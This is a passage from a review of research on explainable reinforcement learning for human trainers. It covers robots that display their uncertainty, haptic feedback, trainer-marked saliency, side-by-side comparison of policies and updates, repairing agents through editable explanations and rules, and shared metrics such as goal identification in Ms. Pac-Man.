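Their method takes both sides into account. It summarises what the robot has learned as a list $z^*$, which contains two numbers for each feature of the task: the average value that the robot would currently aim for and the spread around it. It then assumes that people expect the options in a question $Q$ to look like what the robot has learned:

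$$P(Q \mid z) \propto e^{-\|(\mu_Q,\,\sigma_Q)-z\|^2}$$

Here $\mu_Q$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the average and spread of the features across the options. Suppose the robot would always stack the dishes with an error of 0 and carry them at an average height of 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. If both options stack the dishes correctly, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, the question matches the robot's state exactly and the expression on the right is 1. If one of them instead misplaces the dishes by 1, the average and spread of the stacking error both rise to 0.5, and the expression falls to 0.61.

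From the last few questions, the program calculates how much probability a person would give to the robot's true state, written $b_H(z^*)$. It then asks the question with the highest value of

$$I(Q) + \lambda\, b_H(z^*)$$

where $I(Q)$ is the amount of information the robot can expect from the answer, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. As the robot learns what the person wants, each answer adds less information, so the second term matters more and the options increasingly show what the robot has learned. In simulations, a robot that used only the second term learned about as slowly as one that asked random questions, while the combination learned as quickly as one that used only the first.

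To check their assumption about how people interpret questions, the researchers first showed the robot's questions to fifty people on Mechanical Turk who did not teach it. These people could tell which features the robot was unsure about. Ten other people then taught a real robot arm three tasks in person. They found the combined questions easier to answer and more revealing than questions chosen only for information, and thought the robot learned equally well from both.

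In a further study, ten new people taught the robot two tasks with each kind of question. In the first task, the robot had to learn which cup to pick up, which shelf to put it on and how far back to place it. The researchers secretly prevented it from learning about the cup. After twelve combined questions, people correctly said that the robot had learned the other two preferences but not the cup. After twelve questions chosen only to gain information, they were undecided about all three.

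In the second task, people could stop as soon as they thought the robot was ready to stack dishes alone. It was usually ready after two to four questions. People stopped after about six with the combined questions, but with the others they answered all twelve and never chose to let the robot work alone.

Few experiments show so directly that an explanation can help trainers decide what to do next. But only ten people took part, and the robot in the comparison gave no other sign of what it had learned. Playing back its current best movement every few questions might have helped as much. The robot also remained unsure about the blocked preference. A robot that had confidently learned the wrong cup would presumably pick up that cup in both options. An attentive trainer might notice, but the researchers did not test this.

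### Feeling where the robot is unsure

A display of the robot's uncertainty is less useful when the robot is confidently wrong, because the display would show low uncertainty. The trainer can still use it to find parts of the task that the robot has hardly seen.

In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning*, Alvarez Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues (2022) wrapped inflatable plastic pouches around a robot arm so that trainers could feel the robot's uncertainty. As a person guides the arm through a task by hand, the pouches inflate wherever the robot is unsure what to do. In a separate test, people could reliably distinguish pressures that differed by about 11%.

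In the first teaching experiment, the researchers trained the arm on expert demonstrations of cleaning tasks with the beginning or the end cut out. Ten participants guided it through each whole task, tried to work out where it was unsure, and then demonstrated only that part. They used three displays: a percentage on a screen, pouches on the table, and pouches wrapped around the arm. With the wrapped pouches, participants spent less time on the second demonstration and reduced the robot's uncertainty more than with either of the other displays. They also identified the right part of the task more accurately than with the pouches on the table, but not significantly more accurately than with the screen.

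All three displays showed the robot's uncertainty, so the experiment did not test whether showing it is better than hiding it. The main measure of success was that same uncertainty, which could fall just as much if someone clearly demonstrated the wrong thing.

The second experiment did include a demonstration without feedback. Twelve other people guided a robot arm through a mock welding task while it prompted them to pay attention to its height, angle or distance from the edge of the table. Pouches that gave all three signals wherever a person held the arm improved the demonstrations about as much as a screen did. People also finished faster with these pouches because they did not have to stop and look up. Assigning each signal to a different part of the arm worked less well because people had to keep moving their hands to feel the signals.

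Practice may again explain some of the improvement, because the demonstration without feedback always came first. The researchers also randomised when the robot asked for help with each feature. The experiment therefore shows that people can follow such prompts while guiding a robot, but provides little evidence of whether they understood what it had learned.

### Correcting the wrong chair leg

Habibian and colleagues' review includes their own experiment comparing explicit signals with none. Twelve people taught a robot arm to assemble a chair. The arm had learned from a few expert examples and still made mistakes. Participants could stop it at any time and move it to the right place, and the program then retrained it on the correction.

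Each participant tried three conditions, in an order that varied between participants. In one, they saw only the arm's movements. In another, a screen showed a simulated arm with balls at the points it was going to move to, green if the robot was confident and red if it was unsure. In the third, an augmented-reality headset displayed these points in the room, and a wristband squeezed when the arm approached a point the robot was unsure about. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (2021) had already reported that combining a headset and a wristband led to more efficient teaching than using either alone.

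To estimate the robot's uncertainty, the program trained several networks on the same examples, each starting from different random weights. It treated the robot as confident if the networks' suggested movements were similar, and as unsure if they differed. But networks trained on the same misleading examples may all suggest the same wrong movement, and the ball would then be green despite the mistake.

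When people saw only the arm's movements, they misread which leg it was aiming for 35% of the time. In one case, the arm was reaching for the leg on the far left, and the participant "corrected" it by moving it to the one on the far right. Nobody made this mistake with either display. After the corrections, the robot also picked up and placed the legs more accurately with either display than without one, and most accurately with the headset and wristband.

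A coloured ball marked where the arm was going, so it is not surprising that people knew. The improvement in the robot's accuracy is better evidence, because it shows that the display affected the result of the teaching. But averaging may also have contributed to the improvement. The robot seems to have followed a single network when people saw only its movements and the average of several networks in the other conditions, and averaging often makes predictions more accurate. It would not explain why the headset and wristband did better than the screen, though, since the program averaged in both cases.

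Participants nevertheless rated the screen highest, partly because the headset was heavy. The review also cites an experiment by Diehl and colleagues in which people spotted faulty movements equally well on a screen and through a headset but preferred the headset.

The coloured balls are local explanations, since they show where the arm will go next. Nobody tested whether participants could predict what the robot would do with a different chair.

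### When the trainer marks what matters

Trainers can also give explanations. From a rating, an agent can learn that an action was bad, but not what it should have noticed. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021) introduced EXPAND, in which the trainer rates an action as good or bad and also marks the parts of the image that matter for it. A program draws boxes around the objects and tracks them from frame to frame, so the trainer mostly has to deselect the irrelevant ones.

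Greydanus and colleagues blurred parts of an image to find out what an agent was using. EXPAND blurs everything that the trainer has left unmarked and trains the agent not to react to the change. It makes several copies of the image with different amounts of blur, applies the trainer's rating to all of them, and penalises any difference in the Q-values:

$$L_I = \frac{1}{g}\sum_{i=1}^{g}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a}\big|Q(s,a)-Q(f_i(s),a)\big|$$

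Here $f_i(s)$ is one of $g$ blurred copies, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. If an agent gives two actions Q-values of 3 and 2, and blurring the background changes these to 2.6 and 2.2, the penalty for that copy is 0.3. The program treats a rating as a fixed judgement of the action, unlike COACH, which assumes that feedback depends on how the agent currently behaves.

Guan and colleagues first tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, using a trained agent to supply the ratings and a hand-written program to mark the objects. In the taxi game and Pong, the agents needed about 35% less practice and feedback to play almost perfectly. In Montezuma's Revenge, they did no better than agents trained without the marks. The researchers also tested EXPAND with human trainers on Enduro, a driving game, with three runs for each method. Trainers had up to 30 minutes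 and gave an average of 2,026 ratings with marks or 2,405 without. The agents trained with marks learned considerably better.

These results show that the marks help the agent, but the trainer gets no information about what the agent has learned. Guan and colleagues report no measure of whether trainers understood the agents better. The agent may still react to scenery that the trainer has deselected, because the program penalises this only in the images the trainer marked and balances the penalty against other training goals. A trainer who assumes that the agent now ignores the scenery could usefully check this with a saliency map of the finished agent.

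Even an agent that looks only at the relevant objects may use them wrongly. In Pong, the program marked both paddles and the ball as relevant. Delfosse and colleagues found agents that followed the opponent's paddle and ignored the ball. Such an agent would still be using only marked objects.

### Explanations attached to the clips

Trainers who compare clips could see an explanation with each one. *Themis* (Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos, 2026) presents software for experiments with this. The software trains a reward model on people's comparisons, much as Christiano and colleagues did, and can add explanations to the clips before people judge them. The explanations can be saliency maps of the agent's networks, summaries of its policy or explanations based on the reward model.

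The software comes with three ready-made methods. Two, Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to a network's output. The third, TracInCP, estimates which training examples most influenced that output. Applied to a reward model, TracInCP could give trainers an approximate list of the earlier comparisons behind a surprising reward, similar to the one Bewley and colleagues could read directly from their tree.

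Chouliaras and colleagues tested whether the software could learn rewards and handle many users. In Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, a program acted as the trainer and chose whichever clip had the higher true score. Agents trained on the resulting reward models did about as well as agents trained on the true score, and sometimes better. Turning on the explanations only made the experiments take longer, as expected, since the program didn't look at them. To test the software with many users, the researchers had up to 1,000 scripted bots log in, watch clips and submit preferences. The typical response time stayed below a tenth of a second at peak load.

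The software makes it easier to test whether explanations help trainers, but these results do not show whether they do. A direct test would give two groups of trainers the same amount of time, show explanations to only one group, and compare the resulting agents in new situations. Merker and colleagues' 2026 study with a robot arm came fairly close, but its participants gave demonstrations instead of comparing clips, and its conditions differed in more than the explanation.

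Explanations could also make the feedback worse. A trainer who sees a strange saliency map over a good move may rate the clip lower, and the reward model would then learn to score the move too low. If a convincing map led the trainer to overlook a bad move, the reward model would learn to score it too high. The reward model receives only the trainer's choice, so it has no way to separate judgements of the explanation from judgements of the behaviour.

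## Judging and repairing an agent after feedback

After each round of feedback, a trainer has to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one. The feedback may have corrected one mistake and introduced another. The trainer has usually watched only a few runs and may have no score to consult.

Watching a summary of each policy may not reveal how the two differ. HIGHLIGHTS, for example, often picks similar high-stakes moments for both policies. If both act the same way at those moments, the summaries will look alike even though the policies differ elsewhere.

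### Finding the moments when two policies disagree

*I Don't Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2021) runs the two policies together instead. One agent, the leader, plays the game, and at every step the program also computes the action the other agent would take. When the two actions differ, the program saves the state and lets the second agent play on alone for a few steps, five in one game and ten in another. It then restores the saved state, and the leader continues until the next disagreement. After ten games the agents swap roles, because the leader's actions determine which parts of the game the program compares them on.

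This produces far more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many are trivial. Two cars may overtake a lorry on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore ranks each disagreement by how far apart it leaves the agents:

$$I = \big|V(s_1) - V(s_2)\big|, \qquad V(s) = V_1(s) + V_2(s)$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the states the two agents have reached, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values the agents give to a state, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the agents rate the first state at 0.9 and 0.8 and the second at 0.3 and 0.4. The sums are 1.7 and 0.7, so the importance is 1. The five most important disagreements become clips that show both agents at once.

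In the first test, 74 Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of Frogger agents that they had not trained. Of the three agents, the best averaged about 110,000 points and the others about 55,000 and 50,000. In all three pairings, people who saw where the two agents disagreed picked the better one significantly more often than people who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each. Several people in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

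In the second test, 45 people judged which of two cars gave higher priority to a goal such as speed or keeping its distance. People did significantly better with disagreement clips for one pair of cars, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. There was no significant difference for the other pair. Neither test found any difference in people's confidence or satisfaction.

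The comparison with HIGHLIGHTS does not show whether the choice of clips or the shared screen made the difference. The ranking also has two weaknesses for someone comparing an agent before and after feedback. First, it depends only on where the agents end up. If one dog crosses a green cell to reach a cell diagonally ahead and the other goes round the green cell, both arrive in two steps, so the program gives the disagreement zero importance and drops it.

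The ranking can also miss a change in what the agent values. Suppose each agent rates its own final state at 0.9 and the other's at 0.4. Both sums are 1.3, so the importance is again zero. An update that taught the agent a new preference could produce this pattern, and a trainer would most want to see that kind of change.

### When a comparison makes an explanation harder

A written explanation can describe a new policy by how it differs from the old one. A trainer who knew the old policy well could read "the same as before, except that it now goes round green cells", which is shorter than a description of the whole policy. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict what an agent will do.

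Participants first memorised the simple rule that a character called Alice followed to move through a maze: go up in the lower half, go down in the upper half, and stay put if blocked. They then read decision trees that described another player. Some trees were complete, while in others some leaves contained only the instruction to do the same as Alice. The researchers generated the players' rules at random and did not train any agents. They recruited 87 people on Mechanical Turk but excluded 36 who failed the practice questions twice.

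People answered faster with the complete tree when both trees were large and when the complete tree was the smaller of the two. When the tree that referred to Alice was about half the size of the complete one, speed did not differ significantly. Accuracy did not differ significantly in any case. The references to Alice never gave a significant advantage, although nearly everyone remembered her rule.

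An agent's previous policy is much harder to remember than Alice's rule, so "the same as before" may help a trainer even less. However, the largest trees had only ten leaves, and Narayanan and colleagues think that references to a known policy might help with trees too big to read in full. They also point out that their participants had to predict one player, while Amitai and Amir's had to choose between two. Contrast may be most useful when people need to judge a difference, as a trainer does when deciding whether to accept an update.

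### Five rounds of corrections

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, asked people who had given the feedback to make that decision. The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls, lava and a goal. A blue ball was worth 4 points, a green one 2 and a red one −2. The agent lost 3 points for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants learned these values in a tutorial and played three games themselves.

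Participants then went through five rounds of training. In each round they watched the agent on one board, reviewed its moves and, wherever they disagreed, gave the action they would have preferred. The program then chose a new policy that agreed with as many as possible of the corrections they had given so far. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse. Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep.

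What they saw depended on their group:

- 62 people saw both policies on the board they had just corrected.
- 73 people saw them on a high-contrast board, chosen because the two policies' scores differed most there.
- 76 people saw them on a board picked at random from a set of 18.
- 69 people saw only a notice that the agent had changed, and the program adopted every update automatically.

The researchers recruited 308 people online, excluded those who gave no relevant corrections or failed an attention check, and analysed the remaining 280. They scored each choice on whether the person kept the policy that did better on the board they had corrected, and separately on whether the person kept the one that did better on average over all 18 boards.

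On the overall measure, people who saw high-contrast boards did better than every other group. Their advantage came mainly from updates that made the agent worse overall, where 72.7% of their choices were correct, compared with 42.0% for people who saw a replay of the original board. The two groups differed only slightly when the update made the agent better. The replay was more useful for judging the original board. After a helpful update, 89.8% of choices were right for that board with the replay, compared with 77.7% with high-contrast boards.

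All three groups with demonstrations saw the policies side by side, so the display alone can't explain the results. Choosing the right situation made a difference, which Amitai and Amir's comparison could not show. The statistical tests seem to have counted every choice separately, even though each person made several, which would make the differences look somewhat more certain than they are.

People did not notice how much better the high-contrast boards worked. Average satisfaction on a seven-point scale was 4.90 with these boards and 4.98 with replays, not a significant difference. People who saw replays agreed more strongly that the demonstrations had shown how their feedback changed the agent. They were right in the narrow sense that they saw the corrected situation again.

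At the end, participants chose whether they or their agent would play one more game for a bonus that depended on the score. In the high-contrast group, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves. No other group showed this pattern. The high-contrast group's final agents averaged 9.77 points, against 9.02 with random boards and 8.11 with automatic updates. People in the high-contrast group also let the agent play most often, but the difference was clearly significant only when compared with the random-board group.

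### Why the replay misled people

Solomon and colleagues attribute the 42.0% to a habit of assuming that feedback helps. The replay may also have been misleading. In the group with automatic updates, 74% of updates improved the agent's result on the corrected board, but only 65% improved its average over all boards. So at least 9% of updates, or about a quarter of those that did not improve the average, improved the result on the board that a replay would have shown. Someone who judged such a replay perfectly would have accepted the update and been marked wrong.

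This makes the result more useful to a trainer, because even a very sceptical trainer could not have found the fault by watching a replay of that kind. They would have needed to see another board.

A real system might not be able to find the right board. Solomon and colleagues' program chose it using the true scoring rule, but a system that learns from feedback has only a learned reward. If that reward did not penalize lava, the old and new policies would score about the same on a board where only the new one walked through lava, so the system would be unlikely to choose that board.

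A program could look for differences in behaviour instead. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes a search for scenarios in which two robots take different actions and finish in different states. Comparing actions alone would not be enough, because two robots moving back and forth in opposite directions could differ at every step and still look much the same. Such a search needs no scoring rule, but it may find differences that a trainer doesn't care about. Solomon and colleagues did not test this kind of search.

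Their updates also changed the agent in unusually consistent ways. The program picked from a small set of policies that the researchers had already trained, each with a different weighting of balls and lava, rather than training the agent on anyone's corrections. Policies like these differ systematically, such as by avoiding lava more or less strictly, so one well-chosen board can show a lot about the change. Real training on a few dozen corrections might instead change the agent slightly in many unrelated situations. No single board would then represent the whole change, and the board with the largest gap might be an exception.

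Participants were also given a scoring rule, so the researchers could mark their choices as right or wrong. Trainers normally rely on their own preferences, which may shift as the agent changes, as people's ratings of the virtual dog did. A trainer might reject an update because it made the agent worse or because they now expected more of it, and the researchers could not have told which from this study.

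### Editing an explanation to change the agent

A trainer who rejects a bad update still has the old agent and its faults. *Interactive Explanations* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) describes a system in which people repair an agent by editing its explanation of what it is doing. The agent learned to play a copy of the video game Super Mario Bros. on the original first level, and the researchers then built a new level in which it failed at three points. It ran into enemies when there were coins above it, hit its head on a platform when it tried to jump on an enemy, and jumped in circles forever near an enemy trapped beside a pipe.

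To make a repair, the user pauses the game, goes back to the moment when the agent went wrong and asks why it chose its action, or why it did not choose another. The program assembles an answer from four parts:

- It finds situations that the agent values about as highly as the present one and names the two features that occur most often among them.
- It states how likely the action is to lead to harm, using phrases such as "almost certain".
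- It simulates the next two seconds and names the part of the reward that grows most as the agent's current goal.
- It compares the result with that of the other action.

Before one collision, for example, the explanation described running right as certain to be safe and gave progress through the level as the goal. The user could see from this that the agent had misjudged the danger and was not trying to deal with the enemy.

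The user can change the features, action and goal in the explanation through menus, for example setting the action to "jump right" and the goal to "kill an enemy", and then submit the new version. The program sets up a small practice area that matches the chosen features. The agent begins each attempt with the suggested action, then follows its old policy, except that it acts at random 20% of the time, and more often after each failure. Only the chosen goal earns a reward. Once the agent has reached it three times, the program works out a new policy for that situation and copies it to every other situation with the same features. This takes 5 to 30 seconds, so the user can watch the result almost at once.

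Thirteen students and staff tried the system. None were experts in reinforcement learning, but about 60% had a background in computer science, and all had played the game before. They had not trained the agent and knew that it would fail. Twelve repaired it well enough for it to finish the level, and fixing the three faults took 24.67 minutes on average. Eight said they could make every change they wanted. Nine preferred to ask only why the agent had not taken a particular action, usually the one they already thought was best.

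The explanations may not have contributed to that preference. Someone who has played Super Mario can see without an explanation that the agent should have jumped, and the menus let them say so. No group had the menus without the explanations, so the study shows that people could repair the agent with this system, but not that the explanations helped. Rachum and colleagues later measured how much explanations help with repairs, but they used a coding model in place of the person.

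The researchers compared the system with retraining. They adjusted the reward and trained eight new agents, which took three to seven hours each. Six overcame every fault except the collisions under coins, and two overcame none. This shows that the patches were fast and could fix a fault that a new reward did not, but it provides little evidence about explanation.

The study measured success on the same level that participants had been repairing. Each patch applied wherever the chosen features matched, so a repair for one enemy could have changed how the agent behaved towards others, and the study did not check for this on new levels. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that contradictory patches can cause unwanted behaviour. Users also have to search the whole video for the moment when things went wrong. Amitai, Amir and Avni, who developed the clip-search tool ASQ-IT, suggest using ASQ-IT to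 find suitable clips and this tool to ask about particular decisions.

### Rules for a kitchen robot

Non-experts can sometimes suggest a good repair when given very little explanation. In *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022) showed 28 Mechanical Turk workers three failures of a simulated kitchen robot. Most had little or no programming experience, and none had trained the robot. The robot could not find a tomato slice for a salad, ran out of wheat flour for a cake, and got stuck on a carpet while delivering coffee. Participants saw a picture of the kitchen, the actions the robot had taken and the action that had failed. They wrote why it had failed and gave a rule for avoiding the problem in future.

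Depending on the task, 71% to 82% of participants understood the failure and 61% to 71% wrote a correct rule. Every group saw the same amount of information, so these figures don't show what the display added. The faults were also easy to see, and the robot reported that it had failed, which an agent that confidently does the wrong thing would not do.

The researchers turned correct rules into *shields*, filters that block or replace certain actions, and retrained the robot with them. With a rule to chop a tomato when there was no slice, the robot relearned the salad task about 30% faster than without a shield. With a rule to use almond flour, it learned to bake the cake in about 100 attempts, while the robot without a shield had not learned it reliably after 500.

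One wrong rule told the robot to fetch a plate and then the tomato slice it could not find, which sent it into an endless loop. Another told it to get past the carpet by moving one cell down, one right and one up. In that kitchen the robot learned faster and earned more reward with this rule than with the correct one, but the rule might send it the wrong way in a different kitchen. A trainer who tested the repair only where the fault had appeared would have preferred the wrong rule. Van Waveren and colleagues propose testing each shield on a range of other scenarios. They also found that correct answers tended to resemble each other more than they resembled wrong ones, which could help filter out mistakes when several people answer, but not when there is only one trainer.

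### Showing the same agent succeeding

People have more trouble when they can't see what caused a failure. Suppose a household robot crashes into a coffee table while fetching a glass mug. The owner may blame the table, when in fact the robot failed because it has only ever seen ceramic mugs. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by showing the owner a version of the scene in which the same robot succeeds.

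The program first gets one demonstration of the right behaviour. It then edits the scene, for example by removing an object or changing its colour, and runs the policy in each edited version to find the smallest edit that makes the policy act like the demonstrator. For example, if the robot succeeds when the mug is ceramic, the program shows the owner this run next to the failure and asks whether the material should matter. If the owner says no, the program makes many copies of the demonstration with different materials and trains the policy on them. If the owner says yes, it does not vary the material.

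Twenty people, only two of whom had worked with machine learning, each judged twelve failures by agents they had not trained, in two simple grid environments and a simulated robot arm. They named the cause of each failure after seeing it alone, and again after also seeing a successful run. They were significantly more accurate the second time in all three environments. The order was always the same, so a second look may account for part of the gain. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the successful run differed from the failure in exactly the feature they had to name.

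To test repairs, the researchers used the share of correct answers participants gave with and without the successful run, not the individual answers. In each case, they varied the correct feature in the training data at that rate and a random feature otherwise. Agents trained at the higher rate adapted more efficiently. A program supplied the demonstrations, which in practice would have to come from the trainer.

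A trainer's knowledge counts most in answering the question about what should matter. In the study, the researchers assigned the goals. When a goal depended on the feature that had changed, as in "go to the blue object", participants correctly said so 79% of the time. In most of the remaining 21% of cases, they would presumably have approved a repair that taught the agent to ignore that feature.

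### Editing the policy itself

*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested repair over several rounds with comparison groups. Fifty people played a cooking game with an AI partner, four times in each of two kitchens. For most groups, the partner's policy was a small decision tree, with two or three leaves at the start. One group could edit the tree between games by adding questions or changing actions. A second group could see the tree but not edit it, and a third played with the same partner without seeing the tree. For a fourth group, the partner was retrained on recent games, and people were then shown the new tree. The last group played with a neural network, which had performed better than the trees in training.

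In a kitchen where the players could work separately or together, people who edited the tree scored higher than those who only looked at it, but no better than people who played with the neural network. Looking at the tree gave no measurable benefit over not seeing it, so reading it seems to have helped only when people could act on what they read. In the other kitchen, where the players had to pass each other ingredients, the neural network was the best partner and editing the tree did not significantly improve scores.

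Each group had only ten people. Participants could also see from the game score how well a change had worked, whereas a trainer without a score would have to judge each edit by watching the agent. Some participants rated the editor's usability as good and others as poor. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who already knew decision trees well improved more over the four games.

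## Tests that compare explanation methods

Paleja and colleagues' five groups all played the same cooking game, so we can compare their scores. Results from separate experiments are much harder to compare. SARFA's saliency maps helped chess players solve puzzles, but in a later study, people who used such maps to name a Ms. Pac-Man agent's goal did no better than guessing. Both results can be true, because a map can help someone find a good chess move without showing them an agent's goal.

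The studies also differ in how easily participants could guess the right answer. Olson and colleagues' participants chose between two agents, while Singh and colleagues' chose from 16 possible answers. The faults and control groups differed too. Ranking the methods fairly would require testing them all with the same agents, faults, questions and control group.

### Measures that studies could share

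*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) proposes a common set of measures, all based on what people can do with an explanation. Five are for debugging an agent and three are for working alongside one. The paper does not include an experiment.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Whether people predict the agent's next move or moves | Says little about long-term aims, and people may guess |
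| Goal | Whether people pick the agent's overall goal from a list | Needs several agents with different, known rewards |
| Sub-goal | Whether people predict what the agent will try to do next | Nobody agrees on what counts as a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual | Whether people know what change would alter the agent's action | Finding the smallest such change takes a lot of computation |
| Time (debugging) | How long people take to answer | Very noisy |
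| Task completion | How well people and agents do a task together | They may do well without the explanation |
| Conflict | How often people and agents get in each other's way | Hard to measure |
| Time (teamwork) | How long the team or its members take | Noisy, and speed may not mean the explanation helped |

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate the measures with a soldier who protects a villager from skeletons on a small map. A person might correctly predict that the soldier will step north without knowing whether it is moving to help the villager or to hunt a skeleton. Asking them to pick the soldier's goal from a list would show whether they know, but only if the list includes the agent's real goal. Someone testing the CoinRun agent might not have thought to list "reach the right-hand end of the level".

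Each measure is also unsuitable for testing some explanations. If an explanation names the next action, predicting that action only shows that the person has read the explanation. The same problem arises when a counterfactual explanation shows the change that people have to find. Sub-goals avoid some of this problem, but researchers would probably have to label them by hand.

Gyevnar and Towers recommend that every study include a group that sees no explanations, to show how many correct answers come from guessing or from how the questions are set up. In some cases, a plain description of the agent's next action could serve the same purpose. They would also keep questionnaires, mainly to check whether people's confidence matches their performance. Someone with a strong but false belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who has seen no explanation.

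### Naming the goal of a Pac-Man agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, used the goal measure to compare four kinds of explanation. They trained a separate Ms. Pac-Man agent for each of four rewards:

- 1 point for each dot eaten
- 1 point for each power pill or ghost eaten
- half a point for every step the agent stayed alive
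- minus half a point for every step it stayed alive, so that it learned to die quickly

The participants were 100 people recruited online who had not trained the agents. In each question, they saw a situation from the game with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. Each person answered four questions for each explanation method, in random order, which gave 400 answers per method.

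| What people saw | Correct answers | People with at least three of four right |
|---|---|---|
| A clip of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 44 |
| Text and a chart of the rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 9 |
| A sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 8 |
| A SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 5 |

If everyone guessed, 25% of answers would be correct and about five people would get at least three right. Only the clips gave clearly better results than guessing for every goal.

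The reward charts came from temporal reward decomposition, which predicts each future reward separately (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024). People who used the charts did better than chance overall, but mostly because of one agent. They recognised the agent trying to die 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one that predicted negative rewards. For the other three, they were right about 30% of the time. To tell those agents apart, people had to work out how large each goal's rewards would be and how often they would come.

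People shown the sentence about the next action did best on the agent that was trying to survive, at 46.5%. But across all agents, they chose "survive" in 144 of the 400 answers and "eat pills and ghosts" in only 59, so some of their success may reflect how often they chose "survive". Towers and colleagues suspect that people prefer to believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots rather than die. A trainer could easily have the same bias, especially towards the goal they had tried to teach.

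The clips did not remove this problem. When the agent was trying to die, people answered correctly 45 times, but 28 times they said it was hunting pills and ghosts, and 21 times that it was trying to survive. They also correctly identified the agent that ate dots only 40.5% of the time, often mistaking it for the one that hunted pills and ghosts.

The best method in this test showed people more of the agent's behaviour without explaining how its network worked. No group saw an ordinary clip of what happened next, so the study can't show whether searching for a similar training situation helped. A clip from early in training could also show something the agent no longer does.

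### Why people misread the saliency maps

After people saw a SARFA map, their most common answer about the agent's goal was wrong for all four agents. They most often thought that the agent eating dots was pursuing pills and ghosts, and that the agent pursuing pills and ghosts was trying to survive. They usually mistook the agent that was trying to survive for a hunter. For the agent that was trying to die, they most often answered that it was eating dots, which they chose 37 times, compared with 25 for the next most common answer.

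Towers and colleagues suggest that a saliency map works only if the objects people consider important for a goal are also the ones important to the network. When they differ, people can consistently reach the same wrong conclusion. The maps also don't show how an object relates to the agent's goal. A ghost may be bright because the goal is to eat it or to get away from it. This could explain why people mistook the hunter for the survivor and vice versa.

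The evidence for consistent misreading is not very strong, though. If everyone had guessed at random, the right answer would have come first for none of the four agents about a third of the time. The 37 votes for eating dots are harder to attribute to chance, but they are the most striking result among the 16 combinations of agent and answer. The safer conclusion is that the maps did not help people recognise goals.

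Saliency maps can still help people find faults. Greydanus and colleagues' maps helped many students notice that an agent relied on a few hint pixels. Those students only had to see that the agent was using something irrelevant, whereas every object in the Pac-Man study could be relevant to more than one goal.

### Confidence and satisfaction

Towers and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer and how well each kind of explanation had helped them understand the goal. In the table, a confident answer is one for which the person chose "confident" or "very confident".

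| Explanation | Confident answers | Accuracy of those answers | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar clips | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| SARFA map | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

People were confident in more than half of their answers about the next-action sentences, but barely more than a quarter of those answers were right. They rated these sentences almost as highly as the clips, although the clips led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The reward charts got the lowest ratings but had the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues note that the charts were the most technical of the four, since people had to understand what a reward is.

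Confidence predicted accuracy only with the clips, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. This excludes the five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right. With the next-action sentences, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. People who spent more time on the survey tended to do only slightly better, and correct answers took noticeably longer than wrong ones only with the next-action sentences.

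Some participants said the task or the explanations confused them, and the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions. Better instructions might have raised the scores, but would not necessarily have made people's confidence more accurate.

Clips had also done well in an earlier survey, where people preferred explanations that show behaviour over time to two existing methods in 80.7% of cases, according to the project page *temporal explanations 4 drl*. Preference and accuracy happened to agree for clips, but not in Solomon and colleagues' study of updates, where people were about equally satisfied with replays and boards even though the boards helped them judge far better.

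People can be satisfied with an explanation that contains no new information. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes an experiment, not involving reinforcement learning, in which 189 people were asked to choose the best age for each of several imaginary Americans to start claiming a state pension. During practice, a third received useful explanations, a third received explanations that told them nothing new, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without help.

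The group with useful explanations made significantly smaller errors than the group with empty ones, and earned higher bonuses than both that group and the group with no explanations. The advantage over no explanations was less certain, because it was significant for the bonuses but not for the size of the errors. Empty explanations were no better than none, but people rated them just as satisfying as the useful ones.

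*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), by the same researchers, argues that comparing an explanation with no explanation is too easy a test, at least for satisfaction, because people like almost any explanation better than none. In the paper's chess experiment, an empty explanation was that a recommended move was "the most advantageous", which players already knew. A useful one was that a pawn would attack the king and a rook at once. For the dog on the grid, "It went right because right was the best move" would be an empty explanation. Showing sentences like this to a control group would reveal whether people benefit from an explanation's content or just like having one.

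Testing people may also make them more realistic about how well they understand. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. A trainer could test their own understanding by predicting what the agent will do in a few new situations before deciding whether to trust it.

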